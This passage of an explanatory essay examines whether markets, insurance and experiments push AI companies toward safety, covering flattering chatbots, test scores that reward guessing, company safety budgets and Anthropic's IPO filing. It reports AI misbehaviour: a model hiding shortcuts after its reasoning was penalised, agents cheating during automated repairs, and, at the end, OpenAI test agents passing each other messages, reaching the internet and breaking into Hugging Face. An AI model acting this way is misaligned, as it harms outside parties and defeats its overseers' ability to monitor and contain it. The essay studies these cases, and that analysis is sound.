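One of the states' demands goes much further. They want the courts to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values, as Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026) explains. This would apply before any harm occurred, so it could in principle help prevent a catastrophe. But a judge would have to decide what counts as ensuring alignment, and researchers don't know how to do that themselves.

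In August, 15 states also demanded an explanation from OpenAI after one of its experimental models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Unlike most members of the public, a company that suffers a break-in knows it has a claim and can pay lawyers to pursue it.

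### Inspectors who worked for the insurer

Insurance can turn a possible future penalty into an annual bill, as it did for boilers after the Civil War. In April 1865 the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than a thousand people, most of them Union soldiers going home. The next year a group of men in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company.

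The company inspected a boiler before insuring it and kept inspecting it while the policy lasted. It could refuse to insure a dangerous boiler or insist on repairs. Inspections cost a large part of its premium income, but each explosion they prevented saved it a claim. The owner of a single boiler might see one explosion in a lifetime, while the insurer saw the faults in thousands of boilers and could learn which faults mattered.

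This is the favourable case in Shavell's model, in which the insurer can observe how careful its customer is. But the insurance worked only for owners who chose to buy it, and boilers continued to explode. An explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people in 1905. The state then wrote compulsory rules for boilers, and in 1915 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a national code.

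Insurers of AI have less to inspect and far less experience with claims. Many have begun by limiting what they cover. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add a standard exclusion for harm from generative AI to ordinary business liability policies. Verisk, which drafts policies for much of the industry, wrote the exclusion. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader one that would remove coverage for almost any use of AI from some of its liability policies.

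Other insurers sell special policies for AI. Munich Re, a German company that now owns Hartford Steam Boiler, has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. A developer might promise customers that its fraud-detection system will miss no more than a certain share of cases. Munich Re's experts test the system and set a price, and the company pays if the system does worse than promised. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, has written a safety standard for AI agents. It has auditors test agents against the standard and arranges insurance for those that pass.

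Insurers are therefore starting to price safety where failures are frequent, measurable and limited in size, and avoiding AI risks where the liability is open-ended. The special policies could work as boiler insurance did if the tests predict which systems will fail, but there have been too few claims so far to tell whether they do. An exclusion gives a business more reason to choose its AI supplier carefully, because the business must bear its own AI losses. But under an exclusion the insurer does not inspect the AI system, and a business too small to pay for the harm it causes is left uninsured.

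### Losses too large to collect

Insurance is cheap when losses are independent. Suppose 1,000 businesses each have a 1% chance every year of an AI failure that costs $10 million. An insurer that covers them all can expect about ten claims a year, or $100 million, and will seldom have to pay more than $200 million. If the businesses all use the same model, and a fault hits all of them at the same time about once a century, the average cost is still $100 million a year. But the insurer must be able to pay $10 billion in one year, so it needs 50 times as much in reserve. It will either charge far more or set a low limit on what it will pay.

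A coverage limit makes the insurer judgment-proof too, because it doesn't pay for damage above the limit. In the earlier example of an AI developer deciding how much to spend on testing, an insurer that would pay at most $500 million has reason to insist on only about $11.5 million of testing. If the damage could reach $100 billion, the right amount would be $38 million.

No insurer is large enough to close this gap for the worst disasters. At $10 million per life, an accident that killed 1% of Americans would do $34 trillion of damage. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, together had less than $1 trillion of capital in 2025, and they also need it for hurricanes and earthquakes. A court could order the developer to pay the rest, but the developer would be bankrupt, and after a bad enough disaster the courts might not be working.

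Any financial penalty for such a disaster therefore has to come before it happens. A court could award much heavier damages when a small accident reveals the risk of a very large one, or a government could charge developers according to the danger they create. Both would require estimating the chance of a disaster that has never occurred, and insurers exclude such disasters because that chance is hard to estimate.

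## Experiments on what users reward and what repairs achieve

Lawsuits and falls in share prices come after somebody has noticed a fault. Experiments can test an earlier step by offering people two AI systems and recording which one they prefer. Researchers can also repair a misbehaving model and check whether it still misbehaves in situations the repair did not cover.

### A small model that people preferred to a large one

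The classic evidence that people want aligned AI comes from OpenAI. The company had trained its GPT-3 model to predict the next word on web pages, which differs from doing what a user asks. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, retrained it in three steps.

1. A team of 40 contractors wrote good answers to users' requests, and the model learned to imitate them.
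2. The contractors ranked the model's own answers to further requests, and a second model learned to predict their rankings.
3. Through reinforcement learning, the first model learned to give answers that the second scored highly.

The contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, even when it was less than a hundredth of the size of GPT-3. When the models were the same size, the contractors chose InstructGPT's answer 85% of the time, and still chose it 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given examples of good answers to copy. In tasks such as summarizing a text the user supplied, InstructGPT invented facts about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%).

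InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, including reading and translation, a loss known as an alignment tax. The researchers greatly reduced this loss by mixing some of the original kind of training back in, and the contractors liked the answers just as much. Aligning the product had made it much more attractive with little loss of its other abilities, as we would expect if the market argument is right.

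Many of the requests came from customers, but the judges were people OpenAI paid, not customers spending their own money. A more serious limitation is that the method improves only what a judge can see. It also did not significantly reduce bias on two standard tests, and bias often harms someone other than the user.

### Models that competed for customers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when developers train models to win customers. They had two small open models, Llama and Qwen, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. Each time, 20 simulated readers (an AI model playing people with different personalities) chose between two versions. The researchers then trained the models on the winning versions. One of their two training methods also taught the models to predict the readers' comments.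 Another AI model then checked how often the texts misled people or encouraged harm.

| Contest | Reported gain | Reported rise in bad behaviour | Share of texts, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% | 14.0% more deceptive marketing | 2.3% to 2.6% |
| Elections | 4.9% | 22.3% more disinformation | 5.7% to 7.0% |
| | | 12.5% more populist rhetoric | 26.7% to 30.0% |
| Social media | 7.5% | 188.6% more disinformation | 1.7% to 4.8% |
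| | | 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour | 1.6% to 1.9% |

The gains are percentage points above a 50% win rate, so the trained sales model beat the untrained one about 56% of the time. The models misled more often even though the researchers had told them to be truthful.

Of these pairs of figures, only the social media ones all come from the same training run. In sales, the run that gained 6.3 points had 5.7% more deception, while the run with 14.0% more deception gained 5.9 points. In the elections, Llama gained 4.9 points, but the reported rises in disinformation and populism came from a Qwen run that gained 2.4 points. The general pattern still holds, since disinformation rose by 26.2% in Llama's best election run. But Llama's social media posts became more popular while containing less disinformation.

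The results also don't show that customers rewarded the deception itself. In the sales run with 14.0% more deception, the model made about 3 more misleading pitches per 1,000 but won about 59 more contests per 1,000, so most of the gain must have come from something else, such as livelier writing. Under one training method, Qwen's sales pitches were misleading over 50% more often, yet it won almost no extra contests. The deception looks more like a by-product of training that customers failed to punish.

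The simulated readers had little chance to punish false claims, because they never received a product. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. A real buyer might discover on delivery that the case wasn't silicone, return it and avoid the seller. Real people also compared pitches from one of the trained sales models with pitches from the untrained model. They preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, but they didn't receive the product either. The experiment therefore leaves out the repeat purchases on which Klein and Leffler's theory depends. It is a better guide to elections and social media, where people seldom learn that a particular claim was false.

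### Advice that tells people they are right

People may also like a fault itself, such as flattery. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on flattery with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two, people imagined being in a dispute where an internet forum had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either defended or criticized them. In the third, 800 people talked to a chatbot about a real conflict from their own lives.

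Participants rated the flattering replies 9–15% higher in quality. They also trusted the flattering AI more and said they were about 13% more likely to use it again. In the live conversations, flattery raised people's ratings of how right they were by 25% and lowered their willingness to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship by 10%. Some of the harm therefore falls on friends or relatives who never used the chatbot.

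The participants were poor at detecting flattery. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that people called the flattering chatbot objective or unbiased about as often as they did the critical one. Telling people that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but did not make the flattery less persuasive.

The comparison was extreme, however. The researchers instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and they did not include a neutral version. People might prefer a tactful, balanced adviser to both. The participants also only said they would return, and nobody asked them to pay.

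Still, the products on sale in 2025 were closer to the flattering version. Across 11 leading models, Cheng and colleagues found that AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They think market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem, because flattery encourages people to use the product. There is some limit, though, since OpenAI withdrew one update of GPT-4o for being too flattering.

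Preference is also an unreliable guide to safety in medicine. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) checked models' safety scores against how often their answers won blind comparisons. Some of the most preferred models had negative average scores for both harmlessness and accuracy, while some much safer models ranked considerably lower. The models did not all answer the same mix of cases, so these results can't establish which model is safest, but they do suggest that a hospital should not choose a model based on which answers people like best.

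### Tests that reward guessing

A buyer who distrusts personal impressions can look at scores on public tests, but these are biased too, because most of the tests reward guessing. They give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with a 20% chance of guessing correctly gains 0.2 points on average by guessing. If the tests deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.6 points on average.

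*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models keep giving confident false answers because tests reward guessing. In their example, two models have the same knowledge, but the one that always guesses scores higher than the one that says when it is unsure. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including SWE-bench, a programming test. It adds that people who rate answers for training often prefer confident ones too.

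Scoring is one cause of false answers. Another is that some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work them out from other facts. Kalai and colleagues show that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has had only its basic training should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to say that it doesn't know, but developers competing for high scores have a reason not to do this.

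Customers can't easily correct for this. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of models' wrong answers expressed no doubt. Answers that expressed doubt were wrong 64% of the time, but a user who trusted all the others would still have been wrong on 40% of them.

A developer that makes its model more honest about uncertainty may fall in the rankings that customers use to choose a model. This could weaken the market's incentive to eliminate false answers, even though they hurt customers. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, want the main tests to stop penalizing uncertainty. They doubt that adding a few tests for false answers would help, because most other tests would still reward guessing. One developer can't solve this alone, since a new scoring method only helps if customers and rival companies adopt it.

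### A race between strangers

Developers also watch each other. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave when they do this. It analysed the choices of 338 people, recruited online, who each played a company racing against one other company.

In every round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. The safe choice moved a player forward one step, while the unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and earned more points immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, but nobody knew when it would end. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, but a winner who had made unsafe choices could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by 10%, 60%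 or 90%, depending on the group.

The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a player's general attitude to risk would matter. The results supported neither prediction.

The rules may explain why a higher maximum made so little difference, since being unsafe occasionally was very tempting even in the most dangerous version, where the maximum was 90%. Suppose a race in that version lasts nine rounds and one player is always safe. If the other is unsafe once, that player wins the race, faces a 10% chance of a setback, and can expect about 99 points. If both are always safe, they split the prize and get 59 points each.

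The clearest other pattern Fernández Domingos and Han found was that people copied their rivals. When two players were level, a player who had just chosen the safe option had almost twice the odds of switching to the unsafe one if the rival had just chosen it.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker, even though the paper's title emphasizes it. If both players had just been safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This estimate was barely statistically significant by the usual threshold, and it was not significant when the analysis left out how the player had started. The effect also seems to have reversed for players who had just been unsafe against a safe rival. These patterns should be tested again because the researchers had not predicted them.

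Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how safely the same people would have played alone. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas in the race theories one careless developer can ruin everybody. The players were also strangers competing for a small payment, while heads of AI companies have boards, regulators and months to think.

If real developers copy each other, safe choices could spread as well as unsafe ones. Players whose rivals had been safe were more likely to become safe themselves. Fudenberg and Koh's agreements depend on this kind of response, which was possible in the experiment because each player could see what the other had just done.

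### A penalty that hid the fault

The market argument also requires repairs that fix the cause of a fault. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google reported accidentally applying a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

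Training can make misbehaviour harder to see without getting rid of it. The penalty would have looked like a great success to anyone who counted only the openly discussed shortcuts. Google cited the accident as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

This is a small example of the kind of repair MIRI's researchers expected, one that satisfies whoever is checking but leaves much of the problem in place. It was a single accidental run, so it provides little evidence of how often ordinary repairs fail this way. Google could recognize the problem because it had also measured the shortcuts the model did not mention. A customer who saw only the finished work would have found the problem much harder to recognize.

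### Ten faults that AI agents could reduce

Repairs can also work well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten known faults, including deception, reward hacking, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and hiding uncertainty. The last two closely resemble the flattery and confident guessing that users and tests reward.

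For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small open model for about half an hour, and used the score to plan its next attempt. The score combined several tests, and a method got no credit unless it improved all of them. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

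For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved the model's result on another test the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers chose for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly kept working in longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

These repairs were cheap. An agent cost about $4 an hour, so five of them could work for two days for $960, not counting the computers that trained the models. The researchers also paid 28 experienced people $150 an hour, or $1,200 for eight hours, to devise methods of their own. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven faults that the humans worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because they could pick the best of about 150 attempts, while the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

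The approach can also work on larger models. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. The result scored 65% on an audit of the ten faults, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But the agent was optimizing for that audit, so the two models may differ more in other respects.

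If such repairs cost so little, flattery and false confidence may persist mainly because companies gain too little from removing them. But the repairs were partial. In two runs meant to stop a model from giving in to users' mistaken beliefs, the best methods closed 23% and 29% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training for other purposes, which a commercial model might well receive.

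When the agents had only one test to improve, their repairs did not carry over to new situations. A company that trains its coding agent until one customer's complaint goes away may get a similarly narrow repair. The agents cheated in 2.4% of attempts, but none of those attempts produced a method that the researchers recommended.

### Faults without a test

All of this depended on tests that already existed, but for many questions in alignment, researchers have to judge which ideas are promising before anyone can measure the results. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) examined whether AI can make that judgment. They asked experienced safety researchers to score research proposals written by an AI model, and assembled 92 pairs in which one proposal had scored clearly higher. They then asked AI models which proposal in each pair the researchers had preferred.

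The best model chose correctly 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Human researchers would agree with the preferred answers an estimated 77% of the time. Each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, which is too much to rank the models reliably, but almost all of them scored close to chance. Some of these models were among the best in the world at other work.

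The best model did better on the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different research questions, getting 69% right. That implies it was right on only about 4 of the other 18, where both proposals addressed the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its assigned question, which a proposal can do well and still be poor research.

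Human judgment is not a very reliable standard either. Before the researchers discussed the proposals, they agreed only an estimated 53% of the time. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% among judgments in which they had strong confidence, and to 77% when Baig and colleagues also excluded close calls. If experts disagree this much about which safety research is worth doing, we can hardly expect a company's customers to reward it for choosing well.

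Even a company with only a mild interest in safety may therefore make cheap repairs to faults it can measure. A manager with a limited budget would sensibly start with these, because each repair improves a score the company can show customers. Chen and colleagues point out that other faults have no test, either because they are new or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to develop one. Some may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each attempted repair takes days to check. The researchers worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than AI's other abilities, for which feedback is easier to get.

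Cheap repairs could free money and staff for these harder problems, or they could let a company report steady progress on alignment while neglecting them. Customers will not determine which happens, because they cannot complain about faults that nobody can yet detect.

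## What AI companies spend on safety and what their customers buy

AI companies seldom publish their safety budgets, which could show how much they care about faults that their customers never see. These budgets would also be hard to draw up, because much of the work has two purposes. Training on human feedback made InstructGPT both better behaved and easier to sell, so OpenAI could have counted the cost as safety or product development. The same team might build a filter that blocks requests for help making weapons, which protects strangers, and one that stops a bank's chatbot from swearing, which mostly protects the bank.

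Outsiders therefore count what they can see, such as staff, published papers and computing power.

### People, papers and grades

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated that about 600 people worldwide worked full-time on technical AI safety, including those at AI companies, and another 500 on related work such as policy. Company teams can shrink quickly. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people at the company had once worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence and that about 16 were left.

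Safety is also a small part of published AI research. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, found in 2024 that about 2% of AI articles from 2017 to 2022 concerned safety, though the number of safety articles had roughly quadrupled. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 relevant papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. The companies had published little or nothing on some subjects, including how groups of AI systems might fail together and the study of deliberately misaligned models. The researchers did not expect companies to gain much more incentive to work on these subjects. Anthropic has since published several studies of deliberately misaligned models, so part of that forecast was too pessimistic.

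Paper counts are a rough guide to spending, because one paper may take a student a summer while another may use thousands of chips, and companies don't publish all their results.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligent AI, grades AI companies on their conduct. For its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025, staff collected evidence on 35 indicators in six areas, and eight outside experts used it to grade the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies (xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba) got a D or D−. No company got better than a D for its plans to control AI that surpasses people.

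The institute organised the 2023 open letter that asked developers to pause for six months, so it has a reason to want low grades. Any bias would probably lower all the grades and leave the ranking much the same. But the experts could grade only what companies had published or told the institute, so a company can raise its grade cheaply by publishing a policy and gets no credit for expensive work that it keeps private.

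### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out, within four years, how to align AI systems much more intelligent than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised this work 20% of the computing power it had already secured, spread over the four years.

The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fixed amount of computing power at a company that was growing very fast. OpenAI later said it had about 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. If "secured" meant the chips OpenAI was already running, a fifth of its 2023 capacity would have been about 2% of its capacity two years later.

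The team apparently did not get even that. Kahn reported in Fortune in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that its share never came close to 20% and that OpenAI's managers repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned that month. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups.

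OpenAI never published how much the team received, so outsiders cannot check Kahn's sources. Customers do not seem to have cared much. ChatGPT kept growing after the team closed, as one would expect if the research concerned future systems and did not improve the product on sale.

### Six per cent of Anthropic's research computing

The best figure for any one company appears in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). In the week of 13–20 July, safety took 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development. According to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), the 6% included work on alignment, safety tests and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The share was 12% where AI agents ran the research.

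Safety's real share of effort may be higher. Anthropic counted projects that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work (Soni, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*). Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that the company also warned that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computers. However, the measurement covered only one week, and Anthropic did it itself.

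Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If the July week was typical, roughly $360 million of that went to safety, which is 4% of the company's total computing bill ($8.95 billion) and about 2% of its revenue ($16.3 billion). This estimate excludes salaries, which may well be the larger cost.

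Doubling the sum to cover a year gives about $0.7 billion. Jones's benchmark of 1% of American GDP is about 400 times as much. If Anthropic's full safety budget were five times its spending on safety computing, and ten companies each spent that much, their combined spending would still be only about an eighth of the benchmark.

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) proposed that large technology companies devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethics. They did not derive this figure from a model of costs and benefits, so it is better treated as the judgement of some prominent researchers. Anthropic's 6% is less than a fifth of the proposed share.

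Better measurements would require records of what each chip was doing. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) proposes that companies log every job with its chip-hours, user, model and data. Auditors could then separate research that makes AI more capable from everything else. Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version would not withstand a company determined to cheat, but that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6%. That would be accurate enough to check whether a company had halved its capability research, but useless for checking a safety share that is itself about 6%.

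### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed publicly to sell shares on the stock market, so it had to publish a prospectus describing its business and the risks to investors. If safety work paid for itself, the prospectus would be a natural place to prove it.

In a draft of its IPO filing seen by Reuters, Anthropic did not disclose how much it spends on safety research and admitted that the returns on this spending were unclear (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). It called building trustworthy AI a collective responsibility and said it believed "that the market will reward it". But it also described safety as competing with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

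Safety work can also delay new models. Anthropic told investors that new models drive its sales and that its safety measures could slow it down relative to less constrained competitors. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* adds that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of the latest quarter's revenue. Revenue that quarter was $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month. If delaying a new model by a month cost Anthropic a tenth of one month's revenue, it would lose $560 million, more than the estimated $360 million for half a year of safety computing.

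Anthropic has accepted at least one such delay. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that the company postponed the first stage of training an advanced model by more than a month to improve protection against theft. A stolen model could endanger the public, but the theft would also give a rival Anthropic's most valuable property, so a company that cared only about profit might have waited too.

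Safety and sales conflict more directly when Anthropic enforces its own rules, because it gives up more revenue as it gets better at catching customers who break them. Anthropic estimates that 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. It keeps earning money from such customers while it investigates them, and it warned investors that stricter enforcement could affect its growth. Some of these customers may have done nothing dangerous, since the estimate includes those who only broke commercial terms.

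Other passages support the market argument. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that it might discover a dangerous ability only after releasing a model, and might then have to withdraw or retrain the model "at significant expense". That is a good commercial reason to test models before release. The incentive is weaker for the largest disasters. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

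Anthropic will not slow down alone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it whatever its rivals do, but thinks the rest of its plan for pacing is worthwhile only if the whole industry joins. The third version of its safety policy had already dropped a commitment to slow or stop by itself if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. The critic Nathan Calvin includes this change in a list of complaints about the company. A firm would behave this way in the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where it is a mistake for a firm to pace alone even though everyone would be better off if all firms did so together.

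thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, also gives the answer of Amodei, who listed decisions that had cost the company something. They include delaying a model called Mythos, filtering requests about biology very aggressively, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. thezvi agrees that the costs were substantial, and thinks the prospectus understates how much Anthropic is willing to pay for safety. A company courting investors has a reason to do that.

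The founders can also overrule the investors, since they will keep 50.1% of the votes. They could spend more on safety than shareholders would like, or less. Safety spending will therefore depend on the founders' convictions as well as market pressure, and it will be hard to tell from the budget alone which was responsible.

### What business customers pay for

In Klein and Leffler's terms, Anthropic has plenty of future profit to lose by cheating its customers. It spent $2.38 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026, which left it about 85 cents of every dollar of revenue, or 66 cents after marketing and fees to partners. A year earlier it had kept 12 cents before those fees. (It still has to pay for research out of what remains.)

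Cheaper competitors are putting pressure on these margins. Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September, and the Chinese company Moonshot sells its Kimi K3.1 Pro for half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. On Vercel, a platform that developers use to build software, models that anyone can download handled more than half of the text traffic in August, up from 13% in April. Yet Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of what Vercel's customers spent on models.

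Many customers, then, will pay extra for a better model, at least for some of their work, but it is hard to tell what they mean by better. An expensive model usually writes better code, follows instructions more closely and makes fewer mistakes, so a purchase does not show which of these the buyer wanted.

*2024: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, a report by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, surveyed 600 people who choose technology for American businesses. As reasons for moving to a new language model, 46% gave security and safety, 44% gave price, and 42% gave performance. This is limited evidence of strong demand for safety, because Menlo is a large investor in Anthropic and the answer does not separate protecting the customer's own data from protecting other people.

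Customers' behavior is more informative, and they tend to choose more capable models. Menlo's *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* found that 66% of businesses had moved to a newer model from the same supplier within the past year, while only 11% had changed suppliers. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 145% in the second quarter of 2026 to 45% in the third, which thezvi attributes partly to disappointing models and an impressive one from OpenAI. A company therefore finds out within a quarter if its next model is late or mediocre, but it gets no comparable signal when its alignment research falls behind.

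### Models that guess

False answers are a cleaner test of demand, because they hurt the customer and outsiders can measure them. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, asks each model difficult factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" measures how often, among the questions the model failed to answer correctly, the model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know.

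Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gave rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at maximum effort, and Carbon ran at high effort.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. If the first gives false answers to 59% of the other 40 questions and the second to 4%, the first gives about 24 false answers and the second gives one or two. In practice, a model that guesses a lot may also know more, so this rate alone doesn't determine how many false answers a customer receives.

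Customers evidently tolerate a lot of guessing. Anthropic sells its models as trustworthy, and thezvi considered Opus 5.5 clearly the best model available in late October, although it guessed on half of the questions it could not answer correctly. This may be partly because programmers are among Anthropic's most important customers. A programmer can often catch faulty code by running it, so a confident mistake does less harm than it would in a legal brief.

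Developers do not seem to need high guessing rates to compete. Carbon took first place on Artificial Analysis's overall index in October, while only selected users had access to it, and it guessed far less than its main rivals. If guessing less reduces ability so little, OpenAI and Anthropic could probably lower their rates without ruining their products. They had not done so by autumn 2026, which suggests that the reward was small, perhaps because, as Kalai and colleagues argued, most of the tests that buyers consult give no credit for admitting ignorance. Artificial Analysis has begun to publish the guessing rates. If buyers start to use them, the rates should fall, much as car makers improved their designs once buyers could compare crash tests.

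### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Customers forced OpenAI to fix ChatGPT quickly when it became too flattering. The company described what went wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users talked to. Among other changes, it added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of earlier answers. Each change looked useful on its own, but together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

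OpenAI's standard tests gave good results, and people in a trial with a small share of users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone. None of the tests that OpenAI required before a release measured flattery. The company relied on the favourable numbers rather than the testers' impressions.

The update went out on 24 and 25 April. Users soon posted conversations in which ChatGPT praised absurd business plans or congratulated someone for giving up medication. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. That night, to reduce the flattery quickly, it changed the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

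OpenAI then changed how it approves releases. It promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when a model's metrics are good. It also said it would add tests for flattery, give more weight to testers' impressions, and let some users try new versions early.

The market argument predicts this sequence fairly well. A fault annoyed customers, they complained in public, and the company withdrew the product within days and worked to prevent a repeat. But users' approval had helped cause the fault, first through the thumbs-up clicks and then through the trial. They objected once the flattery became ridiculous. A slightly subtler version might have stayed on sale, and the experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that people would have trusted it more for agreeing with them.

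Later events support that suspicion. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people missed the older model's warmth that within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers, though not the version it had withdrawn in April. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, The New York Times, 2025) reports that in October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told employees that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a list of goals, including raising the number of daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

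## What AI companies did after the incidents of 2026

The flattering version of GPT-4o annoyed its users, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and data for other developers. This failure was far more serious, but it did not harm OpenAI's customers. AI companies' response to it is the most direct evidence so far on whether a visible failure makes them invest in safety when the victims are outsiders.

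### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not plan to release, both as agents that were supposed to work alone, without the internet. It had switched off some of its product safeguards to see what the models could do without them. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks.

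Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They worked out how to leave each other messages on an internal service that supplied them with software, and then how to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they got into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

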